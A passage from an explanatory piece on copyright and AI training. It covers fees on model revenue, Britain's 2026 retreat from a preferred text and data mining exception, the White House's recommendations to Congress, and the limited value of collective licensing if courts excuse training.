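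Letting developers train for free doesn't guarantee competition either, since they still need chips, engineers and lawyers, and few startups could survive a claim like the one in *Bartz*. Individual licensing may also benefit large firms more by letting them pay authors low prices, as in the model by Dai and colleagues, than by excluding rivals.

A revenue-based fee can miss companies that release a model free and earn their money elsewhere, for example from advertising, and a model anyone can download may have no identifiable seller to charge. The country that charges the fee must also apply it to models trained abroad, or a developer can avoid it by training in Japan and still sell everywhere.

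### London and Washington in 2026

Commercial developers who train AI models on copyrighted works in Britain generally need a licence, because the existing exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government said it preferred an exception like the EU's, which lets copyright owners opt out, along with more openness about training data. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, and only about 3 percent of respondents to the consultation's online survey supported it. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law.

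In recommendations to Congress on AI legislation the same month, the White House said that training on copyrighted material doesn't violate copyright law, but that courts should settle the question and Congress should not interfere. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, as long as the legislation didn't say when developers need a licence.

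That would create something like Dai and colleagues' intermediary, but it would have little to sell. If Judge Stein and the appeals courts excuse training, developers would have little reason to pay a collective for books they would already be allowed to use, except to get clean files or work that isn't yet on sale.
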